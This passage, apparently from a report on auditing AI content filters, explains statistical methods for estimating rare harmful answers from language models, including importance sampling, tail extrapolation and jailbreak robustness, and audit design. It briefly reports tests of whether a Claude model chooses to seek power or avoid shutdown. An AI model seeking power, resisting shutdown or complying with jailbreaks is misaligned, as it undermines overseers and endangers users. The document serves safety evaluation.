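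| Type of request | Harmful answers, altered model | Effective number | Original model's failure rate | Reported error | Typical error, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 24 | 5.9 | 2.59% | 31% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 19 | 4.7 | 3.79% | 44% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 4 | 1.0 | 0.25% | 129% | 28% |

Only 0.4% to 2.3% of the altered model's answers were harmful, compared with 10% in the idealised example. For two of the three types, the original model failed more often than the altered one. The weights were so uneven that 24 harmful answers gave only about as much information as six equally weighted ones. Plain sampling would probably have been more accurate for these requests.

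This result is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. The failures were not very rare, so making them more common could help only a little. Liu and colleagues were also testing a method that competed with their own, so they had less reason than its inventors to find good settings for it. A better-chosen altered model would presumably have failed more often than the original.

In another of their tests, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 stories. Estimates from importance sampling with 14,336 stories varied slightly more from run to run than theory predicts for plain sampling. But only 11% of runs gave an estimate of zero, compared with about 84% expected for plain sampling, so a tester using importance sampling would usually at least learn that the failure exists.

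Liu and colleagues' own method, Weighted Ensemble, uses only the original model. It generates many answers in parallel, pauses them at intervals, and groups the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end badly. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Like importance sampling, this gives an estimate that is correct on average. In the story test, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

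Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the rules change after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure and recalculated the estimates from the same stories. The change made failures more than six times as common. The importance sampling estimate was 3% off under the old definition and 58% off under the new one, because the altered model's stories were concentrated among those that met the old definition. A version of Weighted Ensemble stayed within 4%. An auditor who uses importance sampling would therefore need new samples whenever a policy becomes stricter.

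Importance sampling and the better version of Weighted Ensemble both need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models. Importance sampling can also help developers estimate how often a model fails without a malicious request. Angell and colleagues tested it on 20 leading questions meant to elicit flattery and 20 meant to elicit made-up facts, and it was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The gain was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

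### One request in 25 wordings

Even an accurate estimate of the probability of a harmful answer to one request may be a poor guide to the probability when that request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each, without attempting a jailbreak. Some rewrites changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

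Angell and colleagues checked their estimates with plain sampling, which matters because the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. They sampled 100 answers to each of 100 requests, both in the original wording and in the rewrite with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%.

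The lowest estimates can't be checked like this. For one original wording, Phi-4's estimated probability is 5 in a trillion. This means that the harmful answers the altered model happened to give are extremely improbable for the original model. If the original model can also fail in ways that the altered model seldom does, the true probability could be much higher.

To predict failures in deployment, a tester has to combine the failure probabilities of many requests. If *F*(*t*) is the share of requests whose failure probability is at most *t*, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds *t* is 1 − *F*(*t*)^*n*. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of their rewrites and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. This was an easy test, because rewrites of the same request could appear in both groups. A tester also can't use an observed distribution to predict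 a failure probability higher than the highest one in it.

### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst query will be in a deployment far larger than the test. They start from the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the behaviour in question. A test with one answer per query yields only passes and failures. Elicitation probabilities also show how close each pass came to failing, distinguishing a query that fails once in a thousand tries from one that fails once in a billion.

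The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each of *m* test queries and turn it into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Higher probabilities have higher scores.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share *S* of test queries that score at least as high, which runs from 1/*m* to 10/*m*.
3. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, through these ten points. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
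4. Extend the line to the share 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries in deployment. This gives the score −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which the tester turns back into a probability.

(The paper's own formula for the last step has the wrong sign in front of *b*.)

The line means that −log *p* shrinks by a constant factor every time *n* grows tenfold. For example, in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 might have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 might have at least 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold again.

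| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

Nobody has seen a failure yet, and a plain test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have given a compliance rate of 100%. But according to the forecast, a deployment with a million queries will probably include one that produces a failure about once in 340 tries.

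It also depends heavily on a few queries. If the measured value for 1 in 1,000 had been about a third as high, at 1 in 3.2 million, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would have been about an eighth as high, at 1 in 20,000. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still list it as a limitation.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics dealing with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, log *S* becomes a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume this type partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training. The analogy is a reason to try the assumption, but relying on it requires evidence from the results.

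### How close the forecasts came

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, then measured each query's elicitation probability on four Claude models. They used small groups of queries to forecast the highest probability in much larger groups.

Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. A pool of 100,000 queries allows only one such split, so this figure seems to rest on at most 76 forecasts, one for each combination of substance and model. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside the tenfold range must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average,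 a factor of about 3,000.

A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The gap between the two methods was much wider for forecasts of how many queries would exceed a fixed elicitation probability, such as 50%. The line was off by an average factor of about 6, and the bell curve by an average factor of about 4,500.

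Forecasts based on the line were too low 34% of the time, which would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them. Those based on the bell curve were too low 72% of the time. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk. That may be an advantage in a safety test. Parulekar and Liu compared two other estimators on small models and found that the one that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were treated as much worse than overestimates. The less biased one did better in most tests when both errors were treated as about equally bad.

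Jones and colleagues also applied the method to misaligned actions. They gave a Claude model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 sets of developer instructions. The method forecast the highest probability that the model would make the bad choice, and was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Forecasts matter most for questions where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%. On those questions, the method was off by 14 points and the bell curve by 18.

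### A sentence that stands for a dangerous answer

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that Claude would produce one fixed sentence about each substance, or a keyword in it, rather than how often it gave useful instructions. They did this because the probability can be calculated from the model's word probabilities without generating any answers. But a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one exact sentence may be far below the probability of getting some useful reply. If the two don't rise together, an accurate forecast for the sentence is little help in predicting how often the model gives useful replies.

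They checked this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each of 10,000 queries, they generated 100 or 500 answers and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. Many, but not all, of the resulting tails were roughly straight. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above 50%. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This is not comparable with the factor of 50 in the main experiment, because the forecasts here concerned much larger probabilities, and a forecast for a query that fails half the time can be too high by at most a factor of two.

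A keyword count is also a crude measure, since an answer can mention an ingredient while refusing to help. Random sampling adds another error because the method uses only the highest scores. If all 10,000 queries had a true elicitation probability of 1% and a tester drew 100 answers to each, the highest estimate would be about 6% or 7% by chance. Importance sampling could in principle give better probability estimates for fitting the line. Jones and colleagues suggest it. Angell and colleagues present their method as a way to do it, but they used the observed distribution for their own forecasts instead of fitting a tail.

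### When the tail changes shape

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their experiments ensured this, because one model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same kind of instruction. The results therefore support using the line only to predict the effect of more queries from the same distribution. Conversations from an earlier release would be a reasonable substitute for future ones, although the mix of requests changes from week to week.

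A small group of unusual users can make the forecast far too low even if the overall distribution never changes. Suppose that one query in 100,000 uses a published jailbreak that works 90% of the time. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary queries, and the line through them might give a forecast of 1 in 2,400 for the worst of 100,000 queries, as in the example above. The true value would more likely than not be 90%. A million queries would contain about ten uses of the jailbreak and nine failures. Even an exact importance sampling estimate for each test query would not reveal that the tail departs from the line.

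The attackers in these experiments also don't adapt. Each query is an independent draw, whereas a person attacking a real classifier changes the next attempt in response to the last refusal. The elicitation probability then rises during the attack, so the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which assumes a fixed *p*, doesn't apply.

The last assumption is that the line stays straight far beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested it only up to 90,000 queries, at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, because checking a forecast requires measuring the larger group too. They expect the method to extend to deployments with billions of queries. But ChatGPT receives about 28,000 times as many messages in a day as their largest group contained. In a related experiment on choosing which model should write attacks, the forecasts tended to overestimate more the further they extrapolated.

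## How an auditor should choose and report a test distribution

The forecasts of rare failures may not hold for what people actually type, and the other five cases have similar limits.

| Case | Population | How testers chose the items | What the figures showed | What they could not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web filters, 2006 | Pages in search indexes and search results | Random samples, plus all top results for popular queries | Misses and false alarms of 15 filters and settings in four populations | What children in particular came across |
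| Bluesky's moderation, 2025 | Public posts | 1,000 random posts and 1,000 labelled ones | Most labels were right, but Bluesky missed most unsafe posts | The miss rate to better than 58% to 91%, or how many people saw the posts |
| Redwood's and Anthropic's classifiers | Story snippets, live traffic and attackers' inputs | Random samples, production traffic and paid attacks | How often the classifiers interrupt ordinary use, and how much work an attack takes | The share of real misuse that gets through |
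| ChatGPT on suicide and mental health | Difficult conversations | Picked because models were likely to fail | The newer model did much better on them | How often a user in distress gets a bad reply |
| Replayed conversations | Recent chats with an older model | Random sample | Flag rates, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5 | Very rare failures, or new ways of using a model |
| Rare-failure estimates | Harmful requests and machine-written queries | Repeated sampling, altered models and extrapolation | Failure probabilities far below what a plain test could detect | Failure rates for the requests people really make |

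Only the web filter study measured misses reasonably well on random samples, which was possible because adult pages made up at least 1% of every population. Unsafe posts were more common than that on Bluesky, but the auditors read only 1,000 random posts. Forbidden replies from language models are much rarer, so the models' testers mostly looked for failures.

The cases differ in whether results from the chosen items can be used to estimate performance in real use. Stark weighted search results by how often people had searched for them, and Pinterest knows the probability with which it sampled each post. OpenAI's scores on hard conversations can't be reliably converted into a failure rate in production, although such tests are more useful for comparing two versions of a system.

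### Eight decisions to make before the test

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by planning the whole test before seeing any results.

1. Write down the question, the rule and the population. "How many forbidden replies reach users in a week?" calls for a sample of replies, and "How many users get at least one?" for a sample of users.
2. Draw a random sample from that population. It measures false alarms and, if forbidden items are common enough, prevalence.
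3. Collect a separate set of known forbidden items to measure misses. Record where each one came from and what chance it had of entering the set.
4. Add permitted items that resemble forbidden ones, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, and report their false alarm rate separately, because it can be far higher than the rate for ordinary traffic.
5. Pay attackers who can change their approach after each refusal. Count everyone's hours, including those of people who never got through.
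6. Run the system without the filter on the same items.
7. Fix the sample sizes, the filter's threshold and the judge's instructions, and check the judge against people's labels.
8. Weight the results back to the population, and publish each rate with its interval and the counts behind it.

The sixth step, comparing results with and without the filter, takes little work but is often left out. Suppose a filtered chatbot gives a forbidden answer to 10 of 500 dangerous requests, for a compliance rate of 98%. If the chatbot without its filter gives 12 forbidden answers, the filter stopped only two, but if it gives 300, the filter stopped 290. The auditor can usually collect the unfiltered answers once and then run the filter over them, which also removes the chance differences between two sets of answers. This doesn't work when attackers adapt to the filter, because they would have attacked an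 unfiltered chatbot differently.

The number of test items an auditor needs depends on the question. Hu found that about 100 items per benchmark were enough to rank the models and to show whether each one mainly missed harmful content or flagged harmless content. But half of those items were harmful, and the differences between models were very large. Estimating how often something rare happens in real use requires far more items.

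Weighting also reduces what a sample can tell, and Dobi and colleagues therefore show Pinterest's staff an effective sample size next to each estimate. If *a* is the weight of an item, then

effective sample size = (sum of *a*)² / sum of *a*²

For 500 labels of which 50 have ten times the weight of the rest, the effective sample size is 950² / 5,450, or about 166. Pinterest also stores the sampled items, their weights and the versions of the policy, the prompt and the labelling model. When it changes the model whose risk scores guide the sampling, it draws samples with both the old and the new scores. If the two estimates don't agree within their intervals, something is wrong with the sampling or the weights.

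### What 5,000 labels can buy

Suppose an auditor has time to label 5,000 outputs, about 42 hours of work at 30 seconds each, to test the filter from the opening example. One output in 10,000 is forbidden. The filter misses 10% of those and blocks 0.5% of the permitted ones, but the auditor doesn't know that yet.

If all 5,000 outputs are chosen at random, the auditor would find an average of 0.5 forbidden items and has a 61% chance of finding none, which would leave the miss rate unknown. Even if the auditor were lucky enough to find two and the filter had caught both, the auditor could only conclude that the miss rate was below about 78%.

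The table shows what happens when some of the labels are used on known forbidden items instead. The margins are half the width of a 95% interval, in percentage points. The last column is the rule-of-three bound on prevalence if none of the random outputs is forbidden.

| Known forbidden items | Random outputs | Margin, miss rate | Margin, false alarm rate | Upper bound on prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
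| 0 | 5,000 | unknown | 0.20 | 1 in 1,667 |
| 500 | 4,500 | 2.6 | 0.21 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 1 in 1,333 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 1 in 833 |

With the first 500 forbidden items, an auditor can usefully estimate the previously unknown miss rate, and the figures in the other columns barely worsen. Adding more forbidden items helps only a little.

The auditor should not pool the labels into one accuracy score, because that score would depend on how many of the test items are forbidden. It would be 98.6% with 500 forbidden items but 94.75% with 2,500.

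Prevalence remains the weak spot. The 4,500 random outputs will contain no forbidden item about 64% of the time, and the resulting bound of 1 in 1,500 is nearly seven times the true prevalence. It is still worth having. Multiplied by the highest plausible miss rate, about 13%, it implies that at most 87 forbidden outputs per million reach users. If the auditor had spent all 5,000 labels on random outputs and seen no forbidden one get through, the bound would have been 600 per million. (The smaller figure combines two bounds, either of which can fail, so the confidence is nearer 92% than 95%.)

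An auditor who can see the filter's log can do much better, because counting flags takes no labels. This filter flags about 5,090 outputs per million. If the auditor reads 1,000 of those at random, about 18 will be forbidden, so the filter catches around 92 forbidden outputs per million. Its catch rate on the 500 known items is 90%, so dividing 92 by 0.9 gives a prevalence of about 100 per million, with an interval of roughly 60 to 160. About 10 forbidden outputs per million therefore reach users, with an interval of roughly 6 to 18. With the same 1,000 labels, the auditor can also estimate the false alarm rate to within about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for 4,500 random outputs.

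That leaves 3,500 labels. The auditor should probably use most of them on outputs that the filter passed but a second classifier flags as risky, since these are the only direct evidence of misses in real use. If they included even five of the ten forbidden outputs that got through, the auditor could show the company five concrete failures. To estimate how many forbidden outputs get through, the auditor would also have to give every other passed output a known, nonzero chance of being selected for labeling.

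A second reader should check every output that the first reader marks as forbidden. This takes very little work, and if the first reader wrongly marks even one in 1,000 permitted outputs, that would add four or five false violations to the count for the 4,500 random outputs.

### Why the 500 forbidden items must resemble real ones

The calculation above applies the miss rate measured on the 500 known forbidden items to real use. Suppose that half of the forbidden outputs in real use are blatant and half are veiled, and that the filter misses 2% of the blatant ones and 18% of the veiled ones, or 10% overall. People who write test items from scratch tend to write blatant ones. If 450 of the 500 are blatant, the auditor will measure a miss rate of 3.6%, with a margin of 1.6 points. That interval excludes the true rate of 10%, and adding more items of the same kind would narrow the interval without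 correcting the error.

If the auditor knows that real use is evenly split, weighting the two kinds equally brings the estimate back to 10%. The margin of error grows to 5.4 points because only 50 veiled items now determine half the estimate. With 250 items of each kind, the margin would have been 2.5 points.

An auditor can roughly estimate the true mix of blatant and veiled outputs from the forbidden outputs that the filter caught in use. In this example, 54% of those are blatant and 46% are veiled. Dividing each share by the filter's catch rate for that kind, 98% for blatant and 82% for veiled, recovers the even split. With only 18 caught outputs, the shares would be very rough, and the method fails completely for any kind of content that the filter never catches, such as the insults and threats in the random Bluesky sample.

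The auditor can't draw the 500 items from content the filter under test has already flagged either, because its miss rate on that content is zero by construction. User reports, other classifiers and human writers each overlook different content, which is a good reason to use several of these sources and publish the filter's miss rate on each.

Reworded copies are another trap. If the 500 items are 50 requests in ten wordings each, their effective number is

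500 / (1 + 9*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the filter's results on two wordings of the same request. With *ρ* = 0.5 the 500 items carry as much information as 91 separate ones, and the margin on the miss rate is 6.2 points instead of 2.6.

### How AILuminate turns violation rates into grades

Few published tests follow a procedure like this. AILuminate, from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, is one of the more careful attempts to give buyers a simple result. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes version 1.0, which sends a chatbot prompts about 12 hazards, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. The prompts imitate a user with little or moderate knowledge who wants to harm someone. A group of classifiers then flags responses that break the rules, and the share flagged determines the grade.

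| Grade | Rule-breaking responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good | Less than half as many |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses |

The reference combines the results of the two best-performing open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Comparing systems on the same prompts helps because a raw violation rate depends heavily on how hard the prompts are. If harder prompts doubled every system's violation rate, all the grades up to Very Good would stay the same.

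But the grade also changes with the reference's violation rate. A chatbot that breaks the rules in 1.6% of its responses is rated Good if the reference's rate is 2%, but only Fair if it is 1%. Only Excellent has a fixed limit, a violation rate below 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below this limit takes 3,000 responses with no violations, and another 3,000 for each hazard graded separately.

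AILuminate grades count only violations, so a chatbot that refused every request would be graded Excellent. The grades therefore need a companion figure for refusals of permitted requests. They also don't always show what a filter contributed. On one results page, MLCommons rates Mistral Large with output moderation as Very Good but gives no grade for the same model without moderation. The page also names three systems whose makers had prohibited testing or asked to have their results left out.

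MLCommons is frank about most of the limits. It says that its tests "only have negative predictive power", so a bad grade reveals a problem but a good one doesn't show that a model is safe. This slightly understates what the tests show, because when a model passes prompts that the reference models often fail, that is evidence about how it handles prompts of that kind. But those prompts are easy, because MLCommons's experts designed them to be clear cut.

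### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical framework for AI tests, AI 800-3, in February 2026. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean.

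If a filter always gives the same answer to the same item and misses 50 of 500 forbidden items, its miss rate on those items is exactly 10%. The margin of 2.6 points applies only to the wider population from which the 500 came. Neither figure describes real use unless that population resembles what users encounter, and no formula can establish that it does.

For language models, whose answers vary, the framework also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. If a tester runs *n* questions *k* times each, the variance of the average score is

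(*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*

where *B* is the variance between questions and *W* the variance within them. Suppose that a chatbot fails 10% of the time. If it always fails on one request in ten and never on the others, *W* is zero and repeating the requests is a waste of money. If it fails 10% of the time on every request, *B* is zero and ten repeats of 500 requests are worth as much as 5,000 different ones. NIST gives an example in which a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks but was much more consistent on individual questions in one than in the other.

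In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a more practical draft, AI 800-2, on choosing and running benchmarks and analysing and reporting the results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. Its guide advises evaluators to decide the purpose of an evaluation before choosing a test, use power analysis to check whether the test has enough items, imitate real use as closely as is practical, and validate an automatic judge against people on a representative sample.

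An auditor of filters could adopt all of this almost unchanged. But the guide is mostly about what models can do, and it excludes adversarial testing, automated refusal tests and the interpretation of results. An auditor who wants to know how often a rare forbidden output gets through therefore has to work out the sampling separately.

### What EU law makes platforms report

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires social media companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a common template, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025. Platforms use it to report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", separately for each type of moderation system.

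Read literally, that wording means the three fields would contain only one piece of information. Among posts that software removed, every decision was to remove, so the share of correct decisions equals precision. Recall would be 100% for every platform, because a post that the software missed is not among the removed ones. Platforms can report a meaningful recall only if they also sample posts that they left up. They must describe their method in the accompanying text, so a reader has to check there whether they did.

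The largest platforms must also break the indicators down by official language. Measuring a miss rate of about 10% to within five percentage points takes around 140 known forbidden items per language, or more than 3,300 across the EU's 24 official languages. If 1 in 10,000 posts is forbidden, a random sample would need over 33 million posts to include that many. A precise recall figure for a smaller language therefore deserves suspicion if it is reported without a sample size.

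The template also has a field for a measure of how much forbidden content users saw, such as its share of all views. This measure, called prevalence, may be the most useful figure in the report, but because the field is free text, platforms are unlikely to calculate it in the same way. When the European Commission announced the first reports in the new format, it gave as an example of progress that anyone could now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Volume doesn't show how many of those decisions were right.

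Davy, a former data scientist at Canva, makes this point in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* with Meta's figures on nudity and sexual content. Meta's actions against this content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. That suggests more wrongful removals, but nobody can calculate precision from these figures because people who appeal are not a random sample of those whose posts Meta removed. The implementing act's annex asks for precision and recall by name, so Davy is not quite right that the act left the definitions of the measures alone. Still, given the act's wording, his complaint that the published indicators of accuracy have been close to meaningless is easy to believe.

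### When the traffic is private

Outsiders can't draw random samples of chatbot conversations because the conversations are private, and a company may have good reasons to keep even its totals confidential. Dobi and colleagues publish relative changes because Pinterest treats its absolute prevalence for sensitive policies as confidential. A relative change shows whether prevalence is falling, but an auditor can't use it in the precision formula, which requires absolute prevalence.

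Privacy is a stronger reason against publishing the sample than against auditing it. A company could freeze a week's log and let the auditor supply the random numbers that pick the items. Its own staff could then label those items on its premises, mixed with others whose correct labels only the auditor knows. The company would release only counts and intervals, so no conversation would leave the building. This still relies on the log being complete, which an auditor with access to the systems could check.

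Outsiders without such access can use WildChat as a rough substitute. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that AI companies improve on it by checking new public collections of consented conversations against their private traffic. This would help because outsiders can replay public conversations but can't tell how much the results differ from those in production. For the largest platforms, the DSA also gives approved researchers a right to request internal data, though Davy expects it will be a while before anyone knows what they can learn from it.

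### When developers train on the test

Once a test is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or because its items end up in data collected from the web. MLCommons releases some of its prompts for practice and keeps the rest hidden, which it says helps prevent developers from fitting their systems to the test. NIST (2026) started a programme in July that tests volunteered models on unseen data in a closed environment.

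When test items are hidden, readers can't check whether they are fair or resemble real use. Repeated submissions can also make the best score on a hidden test misleading. If a developer submits 20 versions of a filter to a hidden test of 500 forbidden items, and each version has a true miss rate of 10% and independent errors, the best version will appear to miss about 7.5% by chance. Versions of one filter tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but an auditor should still limit the number of submissions and keep an unused set for the final result. Publishing the practice and hidden scores together would also help. If both sets come from the same source and a filter blocks 99% of the practice items but only 90% of the hidden ones, somebody has tuned it to the practice items.

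Training on the test data is barely a problem when the test is a random sample of next week's traffic, because those conversations don't exist yet. But the mix of traffic changes from week to week, so comparing results over time requires also running the old version of the filter on the new sample.

### If a buyer wants one number

A head teacher choosing a web filter won't read eight tables. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) quotes Peter Mattson of MLCommons defending AILuminate's grades as "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". He has a point, because a buyer with no grade will probably rely on the vendor's compliance rate, which is a worse guide than a grade.

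Any single number has to weigh misses against false alarms, however, and buyers want different weights. A school may accept many wrongly blocked pages to avoid one leak, while a hospital whose staff need to ask about overdoses may not. A short statement with two or three counts avoids choosing the weights and is almost as easy to read. For the filter in the example, the auditor could write: "Out of every million outputs, about 10 forbidden ones reach users (probably between 6 and 18), compared with about 100 if there were no filter. The filter also blocks about 5,000 permitted outputs. These figures are for ordinary use in one week." If people have reason to attack the filter, the auditor should add how many hours paid attackers spent and how many times they got through.
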